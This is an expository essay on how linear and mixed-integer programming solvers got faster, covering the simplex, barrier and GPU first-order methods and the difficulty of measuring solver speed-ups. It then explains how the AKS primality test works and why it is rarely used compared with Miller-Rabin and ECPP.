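In 1994 a journal published a survey by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno of the computational achievements of interior-point methods, along with commentaries. *Commentary—Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods* was by Michael Todd, who had earlier helped extend Karmarkar's method to problems whose optimal value is unknown. Todd recalled the claim that Karmarkar's method was fifty times faster than the simplex method, but he concluded only that simplex and interior-point methods could both now solve problems that had once seemed intractable, and that interior-point methods seemed superior on many very large, sparse linear programs.

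Todd also listed what the theory had not explained. The primal-dual method could safely go 99.95 per cent of the way to the nearest boundary in one step, while affine scaling on the program or its dual alone seemed limited to about 95 per cent. A primal-dual method that aimed straight for the optimum performed poorly, but adding even a tiny pull towards the centre made it highly efficient. Programmers had discovered both facts by experiment.

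Simplex had improved as well. Bixby writes that before Karmarkar, the general feeling was that the method had reached its final level of maturity after nearly forty years. The prospect of a faster method revived interest in simplex, and Bixby gives Karmarkar's work part of the credit for the early development of CPLEX, first released in 1988 with a simplex code. By the early 1990s the leading simplex programs had better rules for choosing the next corner and far better routines for sparse problems, so interior-point methods were being compared with much better simplex programs than the ones Karmarkar had claimed to beat.

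## Where did the later speed-ups in linear programming come from?

Simplex and interior-point codes were competing for the same customers, and their developers spent the 1990s making both faster. Bixby found that from 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. The combined speed-up was more than five million times.

For each model in his test set, Bixby ran the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier algorithms and counted only the fastest. He concedes that the legitimacy of this is debatable. It suits a user who can choose the best method for each model, but the factor of 3,300 doesn't describe the progress of any single algorithm. CPLEX had no barrier code in 1988, so part of the gain came from having more methods to choose from.

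### The factor of 43,000

A larger and better-known figure appears in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), in which the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology repeated an example from the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving a production-planning model would have taken 82 years with the computers and software of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 of this 43-million-fold speed-up to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms.

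The arithmetic is correct. On the 2003 computer, the 1988 software would have needed about 43,000 minutes, or a month. But this is the gain on one model, about 13 times Bixby's average, and gains vary enormously from model to model. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) lists nine models solved with old software on an old computer and new software on a new one, with gains ranging from 33 to 43,725 times.

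### What made the simplex method faster

The bakery example used the primal simplex method, which keeps a workable plan at every step and improves the profit until no better plan exists. The dual simplex method, which Lemke proposed in 1954, instead keeps a set of resource prices that cover the profit on every product. Its plan may violate some constraints, and the method removes these violations step by step. For decades, programmers used it almost exclusively to re-solve a problem after a small change. Around 1990, CPLEX and IBM's rival code OSL turned it into a general-purpose method, and Bixby reports that primal simplex is now rarely the fastest of the three.

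A second improvement was a better rule for choosing the next corner. Dantzig's rule picks the variable that increases the objective most per unit, so its choice depends on the units used to measure each variable. The steepest-edge rule picks the edge that increases the objective most per unit of distance, counting changes in unused resources as part of the distance. In the earlier problem of maximising 10x + y subject to x ≤ 1 and 20x + y ≤ 100, Dantzig's rule visits all four corners. Raising x by one unit adds 10 and uses 1 unit of the first resource and 20 of the second. The distance is √(1 + 1 + 400), or about 20, so the gain is about 0.5 per unit of distance. Raising y by one unit adds only 1, but the distance is √2, so the gain is about 0.7. The steepest-edge rule raises y first and reaches the best corner in one step. Bixby counts the version for the dual simplex method among the most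 important advances of the period, although it did not improve the worst-case bound.

Each step also became faster. The simplex method has to solve systems of linear equations at every corner, and the first program for it, in the early 1950s, computed the full inverse of a matrix each time. Later codes write the matrix as a product of two triangular ones. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* that these factors have fewer non-zero entries than the inverse, and that codes can update them after each step instead of recomputing them. On large models, the solutions of these equations may also be nearly all zeros. Bixby cites a method that Gilbert and Peierls published in 1988, which takes time proportional to the arithmetic needed, so a program doesn't waste time on the zeros.

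Finally, solvers began to shrink models before solving them, a step called presolve. If a bakery has five sacks of flour and each tray of bread uses one, a separate rule against baking more than ten trays is redundant, and presolve deletes it. Presolve also tightens bounds and removes variables that can take only one value. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) timed the commercial solver Gurobi on 20 models with more than ten million non-zero entries each. Its barrier code averaged 416 seconds on the original models and 31 seconds on the presolved ones.

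Several of these ideas were decades old by 1990, but nobody had pursued them because the existing codes looked hard to beat. In a 1986 comparison, the best linear programming code for personal computers was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe code, though the mainframe was only about 15 times faster than the PC. The timing supports Bixby's view that the challenge from Karmarkar revived work on simplex, but nobody can say how soon the same improvements would have come without it.

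### Why barrier codes finish with simplex steps

A barrier code approaches the solution from the inside, so it stops near the optimum but not on a corner. If the bakery earned 2 on every tray of either kind, every plan on the edge between (5, 0) and (3, 2) would earn 10, and a barrier code would typically stop somewhere in the middle of that edge. The major commercial codes therefore add a procedure called crossover, which moves from the barrier solution to a corner and identifies its basis, the set of variables that determines the corner.

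Bixby gives two reasons for running crossover after barrier. Crossover makes up for numerical difficulties that barrier codes often have, and it supplies a basis from which the simplex method can restart. That basis matters because most linear programs that people solve from scratch are the first step in solving a mixed-integer program, and the later steps need it. Barrier steps run well in parallel, but crossover is essentially a simplex computation, and programmers have had little success in making simplex steps parallel. As computers gained more processors, barrier became the fastest method for more of the large models, and crossover took up a growing share of barrier's running time.

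### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. An airline can't fly half a plane, and a power company has to switch each generator on or off. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems, and solving the linear program without the whole-number requirement and then rounding the answer may give a bad plan or an impossible one.

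Suppose the bakery has eight hours of oven time instead of nine and can only bake whole trays. It wants to maximise 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≤ 5 and x + 3y ≤ 8. Without the whole-number rule, the best plan is x = 3.5 and y = 1.5, with a profit of 11.5. Rounding both numbers up breaks both constraints, and rounding both down gives a profit of only 9.

The standard method, branch-and-bound, splits the problem into one where y is at most 1 and one where y is at least 2, since y must be a whole number.

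- With y ≤ 1, the best plan is (4, 1), with a profit of 11.
- With y ≥ 2, the best plan is (2, 2), with a profit of 10.

Both plans contain only whole numbers, so (4, 1) is the best. On larger problems, most branches have fractional answers and need splitting again, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The method can discard a branch as soon as its linear program shows that nothing in it beats the best whole-number plan so far. The dual simplex method is useful here because each branch differs from its parent by a single constraint, so the old resource prices are still valid and only the plan needs repair.

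Cutting planes can avoid much of the branching. Adding the bakery's two constraints gives 2x + 4y ≤ 13, so x + 2y ≤ 6.5. But x + 2y is a whole number, so it can't exceed 6. The new constraint x + 2y ≤ 6 removes the fractional plan (3.5, 1.5) without removing any whole-number plan. Solving the linear program again gives (4, 1), so no branching is needed.

### CPLEX 6.5

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used cutting planes on a travelling salesman problem in 1954, and Ralph Gomory published general ways of generating them in 1958 and 1960. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg modified IBM's commercial code to use them and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did the same with another commercial code in 1987. Vendors still hardly changed the mixed-integer algorithms in their products, which got faster only because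 computers and linear programming did. According to Bixby, the codes of the early 1970s were so dominant that the field stagnated.

CPLEX's developers set out to add as many of the unused ideas as possible to version 6.5, released in 1998. Bixby later ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 to 11, on 1,892 real-world models and identical computers, and found that version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as the version before it. He writes that a standard solver on its default settings could then solve a significant fraction of non-trivial real-world models, arguably for the first time, and that the leading researchers would not have believed this beforehand.

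Bixby founded the company that made CPLEX and ran the test himself, but the result has a good claim to be a capability jump. Based on his overall figure of 29,000, the other ten upgrades improved the speed by an average factor of about 2.2, so version 6.5 delivered roughly three ordinary upgrades at once. It also let users solve models they had previously had to simplify or give up on. The jump came from a company putting gradually accumulated theory into a product, rather than from a new theorem. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cutting plane at a time. The solver slowed most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type, which were 38 years old when CPLEX 6.5 came out.

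### Was CPLEX 11 faster by 29,000 times or by 68?

Bixby got the figure of 29,000 by multiplying the speed-ups from each version to the next. Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 of 1991 directly with CPLEX 11 of 2007, and Koch and colleagues report his result as an average speed-up of 67.9 times on 1,734 models. The two figures cover the same software and period but differ by a factor of more than 400.

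Most of the discrepancy must come from models that the old versions couldn't solve. Bixby limited every run to 30,000 seconds. For each pair of successive versions, he left out models that neither could solve, and if only one version solved a model, he counted the other's time as 30,000 seconds. An invented example with three versions and two models shows the effect.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
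|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hard model | unsolved | unsolved | 300 seconds |

From A to B, only the easy model counts, and the speed-up is 100. From B to C, the speed-up is 1 on the easy model and 30,000/300 = 100 on the hard one. The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is √(1 × 100) = 10. Multiplying the averages for the two steps gives 100 × 10 = 1,000. But comparing A directly with C gives a speed-up of 100 on each model, so the average is 100.

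The chained figure is higher because it applies the gain from A to B to the hard model too, although neither version solved it. This may be right, since version A might have needed 300,000 seconds or far more. The direct figure can understate the gain because it treats version A as if it would have finished at 30,000 seconds. The measured gain on the hard model therefore can't exceed 100, however slow version A was.

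Lodi's average probably also includes many models that neither version solved. He found that, within 30,000 seconds, version 1.2 solved 15 per cent of a set of 1,852 models and version 11 solved 67 per cent, or about 1,240. If the 1,734 models in his speed comparison came from that set, nearly 500 of them were unsolved by either version and counted as no improvement. Leaving them out would raise his average to about 360, still far below 29,000.

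The 29,000 figure is a projection, as Bixby says himself, though neither number is a mistake. Measuring it directly under his time limit would require the typical model to go from unsolved after more than eight hours to solved in about one second. The change from 15 to 67 per cent depends much less on choices like the time limit, and it is a better guide to what users could do.

### Twenty more years

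To measure how much solvers had improved since about 2001, Koch and colleagues ran old and new programs on the same modern computer and, for each model, compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The old solvers were releases of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were releases from 2017 to 2020 of those three as well as Gurobi and COPT. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the same old code on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on the modern computer.

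| | Algorithms | Hardware | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 9 times | about 20 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 50 times | about 20 times | about 1,000 times |

The gain for linear programs was about 12 per cent a year, compared with 66 per cent a year in Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2004. Some of it came from parallel computing, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old ones used one. Koch and colleagues say there was little theoretical progress in linear programming over these years, and Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

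The factor of 50 for mixed-integer programs covers only the 105 of 339 models that both the old and the new solvers solved within 24 hours. It leaves out the most important change, the models that only the new solvers could solve in that time. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard public collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 models within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues refused to combine the two results into one number, and showed that they could easily have obtained almost any number they liked. The next table gives the "speed-up" on the MIPLIB models under different rules.

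| How to count a model that a solver fails to solve | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Their own figures have biases too. Vendors tune their solvers on MIPLIB, which makes new versions look better than they are, and people tend to submit models to such collections because they are difficult. On the other hand, users avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so a collection may lack the problems that would benefit most from future improvements.

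Faster computers could not have produced the same result for mixed-integer programs. The old solvers usually finished fairly quickly or not at all, and took between two and 24 hours on only 14 models, so even a much faster machine would have solved few more. Given enough time and memory, though, the old codes could solve every linear program in the test that the new ones could. Two decades of better software therefore mostly saved time on linear programs, but also made it possible to solve mixed-integer programs that the old solvers could not.

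### First-order methods on graphics processors

The newest methods came from a change in hardware. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. This is ideal for multiplying a matrix by a vector, but much less suitable for simplex steps, which must run in sequence, or for the matrix factorisations in barrier codes. Factorisations also take a lot of memory. In Lu and Yang's measurements on 383 models, whose data took up about 5 megabytes on average, a matrix-vector product needed 1 megabyte of extra memory and a Cholesky factorisation needed 481.

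PDLP, which appeared as a research code in 2021 and in Google's open-source OR-Tools package in 2022, avoids factorisation altogether. It is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the function at the current point, and its core is an algorithm that researchers originally developed for image processing. To minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, it keeps a plan x and a list of prices y, one for each constraint, and updates them in turn:

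x_new = max(0, x + η(Aᵀy − c))

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

Here η and σ are step sizes. The first line increases a variable if it is worth more at current prices than it costs, and decreases it otherwise. The second line raises the price of anything in short supply. It uses 2x_new − x, a guess at where the plan is heading, instead of the new plan itself.

The guess is essential. Lu and Yang's smallest example has one variable, the constraint x = 3 and no cost, so the solution is x = 3 with a price of zero. If we start one unit away from the right plan and two from the right price, the distance from the solution is 2.24. With a step size of 0.2, updating both numbers from their old values increases the distance to 2.28 after one step, and further steps spiral outwards. The two-line method reduces the distance to 2.16 after one step, and further steps spiral inwards.

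Each step takes little computation, but the method may need a huge number of them. The basic method solved only 113 of the 383 models to moderate accuracy within 100,000 steps. PDLP's developers added improvements such as rescaling the data, adjusting the step sizes and restarting from the average of recent points, which lies near the centre of the spiral. With these, it solved 371. Restarting also improves the proven bound on the number of steps, which then grows linearly with a condition number, a measure of how awkward the model is, instead of with its square.

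Lu and Yang released a GPU version, cuPDLP, in November 2023. They later compared it and a refined variant, both running on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with Gurobi running on a conventional processor with 16 threads. The table gives average times in seconds for the refined variant and Gurobi's barrier code, after Gurobi's presolve. The accuracy is roughly the relative error allowed for each program in the constraints and in the gap between the plan's value and the value given by the prices.

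| Models | GPU, accuracy 10^−4 | Barrier, accuracy 10^−4 | GPU, accuracy 10^−8 | Barrier, accuracy 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 small | 4.0 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.3 |
| 94 medium | 6.5 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
| 20 large | 17.1 | 30.7 | 56.2 | 33.5 |
| All 383 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 5.0 |

The GPU method was faster on medium and large models at an accuracy of one part in ten thousand, but slower on every group at one part in a hundred million. The barrier code took almost no longer at the higher accuracy. The comparison favors the GPU because an H100 is far more expensive than the processor Gurobi ran on, and because Gurobi's accuracy test was stricter. It also favors the barrier code, which ran without crossover, a step that would have added to its time.

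The method is still improving quickly. In *cuPDLPx*, Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) changed the restarts and the way the program balances its two step sizes, and reported speed-ups of 2.5 to 5 times over cuPDLP on models from MIPLIB. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the matrix into blocks, one for each of up to eight GPUs, which multiply their own blocks and then add up the results. The average time on a standard set of public test problems fell only from 21.3 to 18.4 seconds, but the time on a network-flow model with 126 million variables fell from 49 minutes to 8.

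Progress has been most dramatic on zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables. No code could solve it when it became public in January 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and Koch and colleagues later solved it in 16.5 hours with a newer barrier code on 88 processor cores. Li and colleagues solved it in 812 seconds on one GPU and 245 seconds on eight, but only to an accuracy of 10^−6 and without finding a corner of the feasible region.

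These are mostly developers' own tests, and the lead author of *D-PDLP* did the work as an intern at the company that makes COPT. Hans Mittelmann at Arizona State University runs the best-known independent benchmarks. According to Lu and Yang, a C version of cuPDLP was 2.3 times slower than the leading conventional solver in his early 2025 tests, and 1.84 times slower when the answer had to be a corner. Gurobi likewise found that conventional methods were still faster on most of its internal test models. Nvidia reported better results for its own version, though it required an accuracy of only 10^−4. That version was faster than a leading conventional solver on 60 per cent of the models that both solved correctly, and 5,000 times faster on one of them.

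Vendors adopted the method anyway, and much faster than they had adopted cutting planes. COPT, Xpress and the open-source solver HiGHS all added a version within six months of cuPDLP's release, and Gurobi 12 can run one on a GPU. They offer it alongside simplex and barrier because the best choice depends on the model.

For mixed-integer programming, the main obstacle is crossover, which can be very slow when it starts from a rough solution. Lu and Yang consider efficient crossover for first-order methods an open problem. But a rough solution can still help find a good whole-number solution. Lu and Yang cite work on scheduling power plants that used PDLP this way on models with up to 8 million variables and found workable schedules within hours, while commercial solvers had found none after two days.

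## How does the AKS primality test work, and why is it hardly used?

Karmarkar's theorem eventually led to software that people use every day, though by an indirect route. In August 2002 Manindra Agrawal and his students Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, announced an algorithm that experts admired just as much and that almost nobody has used since. It decides whether a whole number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. People call it the AKS test, after its authors' initials. (The AKS sorting network, another impractical result, has different authors.)

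To make a key for RSA, a widely used encryption system, a computer finds two large random primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 binary digits, or about 309 decimal digits. Testing whether a number n of this size is prime by trial division could take about 10^154 divisions, even if the computer stops at √n.

Before 2002, every fast primality test made random choices, relied on an unproved hypothesis or took slightly longer than polynomial time. In *PRIMES is in P*, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004) gave the first test with none of these drawbacks. The P in the title is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

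### From Fermat's little theorem to the AKS test

By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, written a^(n−1) ≡ 1 (mod n). A computer can check this quickly by repeated squaring. To find 2^340, it calculates 2^2, 2^4, 2^8 and so on up to 2^256, then multiplies together the powers it needs. A number that fails the check is composite (not prime), but the check reveals none of its factors.

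Some composite numbers also pass, such as 341 = 11 × 31. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, we have 2^10 ≡ 1 (mod 341), so 2^340 = (2^10)^34 ≡ 1. The number 341 fails for a = 3, but the Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, pass for every a that shares no factor with them.

The AKS test starts from a version of Fermat's theorem for polynomials, which has no such exceptions. If a and n share no factor, then n is prime exactly when

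(x − a)^n ≡ x^n − a (mod n),

meaning that the coefficients of each power of x on the two sides leave the same remainder on division by n. For a prime such as 5,

(x − 1)^5 = x^5 − 5x^4 + 10x^3 − 10x^2 + 5x − 1,

and 5 divides all the middle coefficients, which leaves x^5 − 1. For 6, the expansion of (x − 1)^6 has middle coefficients of −6, 15, −20, 15 and −6, and 6 does not divide 15 or 20. Every composite number has at least one middle coefficient that gives it away.

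This test is correct but impractical, because the expansion has n + 1 coefficients. Bornemann (2003) notes in *PRIMES Is in P* that computing them takes longer than the sieve of Eratosthenes. AKS therefore works modulo x^r − 1 for some fairly small r, which means replacing x^r by 1 wherever it appears. Then x^(r+1) becomes x, x^(r+2) becomes x^2, and no polynomial has more than r coefficients. Primes still pass, but some composite numbers may now pass too.

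The number 341 shows both the danger and the way out. With r = 2 and a = 1, we replace x^2 by 1, so

(x − 1)^2 = x^2 − 2x + 1 = −2(x − 1).

Each extra factor of x − 1 therefore just multiplies the result by −2, and (x − 1)^341 = 2^340(x − 1). We already know that 2^340 ≡ 1, so this is x − 1. The other side, x^341 − 1, also becomes x − 1, and 341 passes. With r = 3, we replace x^3 by 1 and get

(x − 1)^3 = −3x^2 + 3x = −3x(x − 1).

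Each extra pair of factors multiplies the result by −3x, so (x − 1)^341 = (−3x)^170(x − 1) = 3^170(1 − x^2). Dividing 3^170 by 341 leaves a remainder of 67, so the left side is 67 − 67x^2. The right side is x^2 − 1, which is different, so 341 is composite.

Agrawal and his students found an r, and a count of values of a to check, that are large enough to rule out every composite number and small enough to keep the running time polynomial. The published test has four main steps.

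1. If n is a perfect power, such as 5^3, it is composite.
2. Find the smallest r for which the powers n, n^2, n^3, … take more than (log₂ n)^2 steps to reach a remainder of 1 on division by r.
3. If any number up to r has a factor in common with n (other than n itself), n is composite. Otherwise, if n is no larger than r, it is prime.
4. Check that (x + a)^n ≡ x^n + a, modulo n and x^r − 1, for every a from 1 to √φ(r) · log₂ n. Here φ(r) counts the numbers below r that share no factor with r. If any check fails, n is composite. Otherwise it is prime.

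For n = 31, (log₂ 31)^2 is about 24.5. The smallest suitable r is 29, and a runs from 1 to 26. The test therefore raises 26 polynomials to the 31st power to prove something that follows from dividing 31 by 2, 3 and 5. (Step 3 has already tried those divisors, as it does for all small numbers. For large n, r is far below √n, and step 4 becomes essential.)

### Why no composite number passes

Suppose that some n with at least two different prime factors passed every check, and let p be one of those factors. Agrawal and his students call a number m introspective for a polynomial f(x) if f(x)^m = f(x^m), modulo p and x^r − 1. For each polynomial x + a in step 4, p is introspective because it is prime, and n is introspective because it passed. They show that n/p is then introspective too, as is any product of introspective numbers. There are therefore infinitely many introspective numbers of the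 form (n/p)^i · p^j.

These numbers can leave only a limited number of remainders on division by r, say t. If i and j each run from 0 to √t, there are more than t combinations, so two of the resulting numbers, m₁ and m₂, leave the same remainder. Because x^r counts as 1, x^m₁ and x^m₂ are then equal. It follows that f^m₁ = f^m₂ whenever f is a product of the polynomials x + a, which makes every such f a solution of the equation

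Y^m₁ − Y^m₂ = 0.

In the number system the proof uses, an equation cannot have more solutions than its degree, which here is at most n^√t. But step 4 requires enough values of a to produce more than n^√t different products. This is a contradiction, so n must be a prime or a power of a prime, and step 1 has already ruled out the powers.

Most of this is undergraduate algebra. Kayal and Saxena had finished their bachelor's degrees that spring, and in their final-year project they had studied the same congruence, fixing *a* at 1 and varying *r*. According to Bornemann, the breakthrough came on the morning of 10 July, after they decided to fix *r* and vary *a*.

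### The exponent

The first version of the proof gave a running time of about the 12th power of the number of digits. It relied on a deep theorem by Étienne Fouvry about primes r for which r − 1 has a large prime factor. Agrawal told Bornemann that the three had tried to follow Fouvry's proof and given up. Hendrik Lenstra soon found a better way to count the products in the argument above. This lowered the exponent when combined with Fouvry's theorem, and it also gave a weaker bound without the theorem.

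In practice, the test's running time should grow roughly as (log n)^6. If there is a suitable r just above (log n)^2, step 4 checks about (log n)^2 values of a. Each value requires about log n squarings of a polynomial with about (log n)^2 coefficients, and each coefficient takes roughly log n work, so the exponents add up to 6. Such an r exists if Sophie Germain primes, the primes q for which 2q + 1 is also prime, are as common as number theorists expect, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of them.

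Lenstra and Carl Pomerance then proved the exponent 6 without this assumption. Pomerance explains in *Recent developments in primality testing* that the congruence holds for primes modulo any polynomial, so one may replace x^r − 1 with a more carefully chosen polynomial. The Prime Pages' *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm* credits Pedro Berrizbeitia with a shortcut that lowers the exponent to 4 for some primes. Qi Cheng extended it to more primes and Daniel Bernstein to all of them, but this brought back some random choices.

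| Version | Exponent | Basis | Effect of doubling the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2002 | 12 | proved | about 4,100 times the work |
| Published version, elementary proof | 10.5 | proved | about 1,450 times |
| Published version, using Fouvry's theorem | 7.5 | proved | about 180 times |
| Published version, expected behaviour | 6 | conjecture about Sophie Germain primes | 64 times |
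| Lenstra and Pomerance | 6 | proved | 64 times |
| Bernstein | 4 | uses random choices | 16 times |

(The exponents ignore smaller factors.) Two earlier students in Kanpur, Rajat Bhattacharjee and Prashant Pandey, had conjectured that a single value of a is enough, which would give an exponent of 3. They had tested the conjecture for r up to 100 and n up to 10^10, but Lenstra and Pomerance have given a heuristic argument that it is false.

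### The tests that people already had

Most cryptographic software uses the Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of Fermat's. It writes n − 1 as an odd number d times a power of 2, picks a random a, computes a^d modulo n, and squares the result repeatedly until it reaches a^(n−1). Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so if squaring any other number gives 1, n is composite. For n = 341 and a = 2, we have 340 = 4 × 85 and 2^85 ≡ 32, and the next square is 32^2 = 1,024 ≡ 1. This shows that 341 is composite, which Fermat's test failed to detect with the same a.

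A composite number survives k rounds with a probability below 4^−k, which is about 10^−24 for 40 rounds. Boaz Miller, in *What Does it Mean that PRIMES is in P?*, points out that a bug, a hardware fault or a cosmic ray that changes the computer's memory can also make a deterministic test give a wrong answer. He argues that probabilistic and deterministic tests are equally reliable in practice.

Mathematicians who want a proof of primality had other methods. Leonard Adleman, Pomerance and Robert Rumely published a deterministic test in 1983 that applies a relative of Fermat's theorem to number systems containing roots of unity (solutions of x^m = 1). Its running time is

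(log n)^(c · log log log n)

for some constant c. This is not polynomial, because the exponent keeps growing, but it grows extraordinarily slowly. For a 1,024-bit number the triple logarithm is about 1.9, and it reaches 4 only for numbers with some 2 × 10^23 digits.

The other method is elliptic curve primality proving, or ECPP, which A. O. L. Atkin developed from a 1986 idea of Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian. An elliptic curve modulo n is the set of solutions of an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + ax + b, plus one extra point, with a rule for adding points. Adding enough copies of a point gives the extra point, and the smallest number of copies needed is the point's order.

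Suppose we find a point on the curve whose order is a prime q larger than (n^(1/4) + 1)^2. If n were composite, it would have a prime factor p no larger than √n. The same curve modulo p has at most (√p + 1)^2 points, which is too few for a point of order q. So n is prime if q is. We then prove q prime in the same way with a smaller number, and continue until the numbers are small enough to check directly. Kiss (2015), in *Primality Proofs with Elliptic Curves*, describes this as going down through a sequence of probable primes, then verifying them from the bottom up.

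Finding a good curve takes luck, since the number of points on it must be a product of small primes and one large probable prime. Bad luck makes ECPP slower but doesn't make its result wrong. ECPP also produces a certificate, the list of curves and points, which others can check in much less time than it took to find. A positive result from the AKS test has no such certificate. According to Cheng's *Primality Proving via One Round in ECPP and One Iteration in AKS*, verifying that result takes about as long as obtaining it.

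| Test | Can it give a wrong answer? | Does it use random choices? | Is polynomial time proved for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Rabin | yes, very rarely | yes | yes |
| Miller's 1975 version | only if the extended Riemann hypothesis is false | no | yes |
| Adleman, Pomerance and Rumely | no | no | no |
| ECPP | no | yes | no |
| Adleman and Huang (1992), related to ECPP | no | yes | yes, on average over the random choices |
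| AKS | no | no | yes |

### The cost of testing a 1,024-bit prime

For a 1,024-bit prime n, log₂ n is about 1,024 and its square is 1,048,576. Step 2 of the published test requires that the first power of n to leave a remainder of 1 on division by r have an exponent greater than this square. That exponent is never more than φ(r), so φ(r), and therefore r, must be above 1,048,576. The number of values of a is √φ(r) · log₂ n, which is at least 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million.

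Raising a polynomial to the power n takes about 1,024 squarings. Even if each squaring needed only one multiplication modulo n for each coefficient, the total would be

2^20 values of a × 2^10 squarings × 2^20 coefficients = 2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 multiplications.

This is a lower estimate. Textbook polynomial multiplication multiplies every coefficient by every other, which raises the total to about 10^21. Fast methods come much closer to the lower figure but don't reach it. The August 2002 version needed even more work. It required r − 1 to have a prime factor above 4√r · log₂ n, and a to run up to 2√r · log₂ n. That means r is at least 67 million and a takes nearly 17 million values, so the lower estimate for this version is 2^60, or about 10^18.

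One round of Miller–Rabin also takes about 1,024 squarings, but it squares single numbers, while AKS squares polynomials with a million coefficients. Forty rounds take 40 × 1,024 = 40,960 multiplications, and the published AKS test takes about 27 billion times as many. At a million multiplications a second, Miller–Rabin would finish in 0.04 seconds and AKS in 36 years at best. Each AKS polynomial would take up 134 megabytes of memory.

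### Measured times

Crandall and Papadopoulos (2003), in *On the implementation of AKS-class primality tests*, programmed Lenstra's early variant of the test on a 1-gigahertz Apple computer. Their routine for multiplying large integers squared numbers in about an eighth of the time that a popular library took. The test took about 1,000 · (ln p)^6 clock cycles for a prime p, closely matching the predicted 6th-power growth. A 30-digit prime took about a day, and by the same formula a 309-digit prime would have taken about 4,000 years.

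However, the variants were improving fast. Crandall and Papadopoulos report that in March 2003, seven months after the announcement, Bernstein proved a number of about 300 digits prime in roughly a day on an 800-megahertz Pentium III. His version with exponent 4 had made it feasible to test primes of cryptographic size. Early that year, Bornemann estimated that an AKS test of a 512-bit prime would take a couple of days on an ordinary PC, even after several mathematicians had reduced the constant by a factor of at least two million. ECPP needed a couple of seconds, and Miller–Rabin a fraction of a second.

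Bornemann concluded that AKS was still about 10^5 times slower than ECPP, and he expected the gap to narrow as the algorithm matured. It does not appear to have narrowed in published programs. Jacobsen (2014), in *Math::Prime::Util, April update*, made his AKS code about 200 times faster and believed it was the fastest publicly available, but it was "still millions of times slower than ECPP". Jacobsen (2016), in *aks.c*, used one of Bernstein's theorems to make the code another 10 to 20 times faster.

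A large constant factor explains only part of this gap, because ECPP's running time also has a lower exponent. *FastECPP over MPI* (Enge, 2024) gives the exponent as 4 for the fastest version of ECPP, against 6 for the best deterministic AKS variant. The ECPP exponent rests on heuristic arguments, but experiments agree with it fairly well. If it is right, the deterministic AKS test falls further behind ECPP as the numbers grow and never overtakes it.

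AKS must eventually become faster than the test of Adleman, Pomerance and Rumely, because the exponent in that test's running time grows without limit as n increases. Ignoring constant factors, and taking 6 as the exponent for AKS, this happens when c · log log log n exceeds 6. If c were 1, n would need around 10^175 digits. If c were 2, n would need about 230 million digits, roughly two thousand times as many as the largest number proved prime by a general-purpose method.

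The largest number proved prime with ECPP has 109,297 digits, all of them ones. The Prime Pages' *Elliptic Curve Primality Proof* dates the record to May 2025. Enge explains in *Primality record with ECPP* that he and Paul Underwood spent about two years on it, using 87 CPU-years to find the sequence of curve parameters and 133 to construct the curves. (A CPU-year is one processor core running for a year.) The certificate for his previous record, a number with 86,453 digits, took 408 CPU-years to produce and only 190 CPU-days to check. The next candidate consisting only of ones has 270,343 digits, and Enge estimates that proving it prime in the same way would take 66 years.

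Bernstein's variant of AKS has the same exponent as ECPP, so comparing them at this size shows the difference in their constants. His time of one day for 300 digits, scaled by the fourth power of the number of digits, becomes 48 million years for 109,297 digits. A modern core might be twenty times as fast as his Pentium but would still need more than two million years, about ten thousand times as long as Enge and Underwood's computation. This rough extrapolation ignores any later improvements to Bernstein's method.

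(The largest known primes have millions of digits, but they have special forms, such as 2^q − 1, for which much faster tests exist.)

### The reception in 2002

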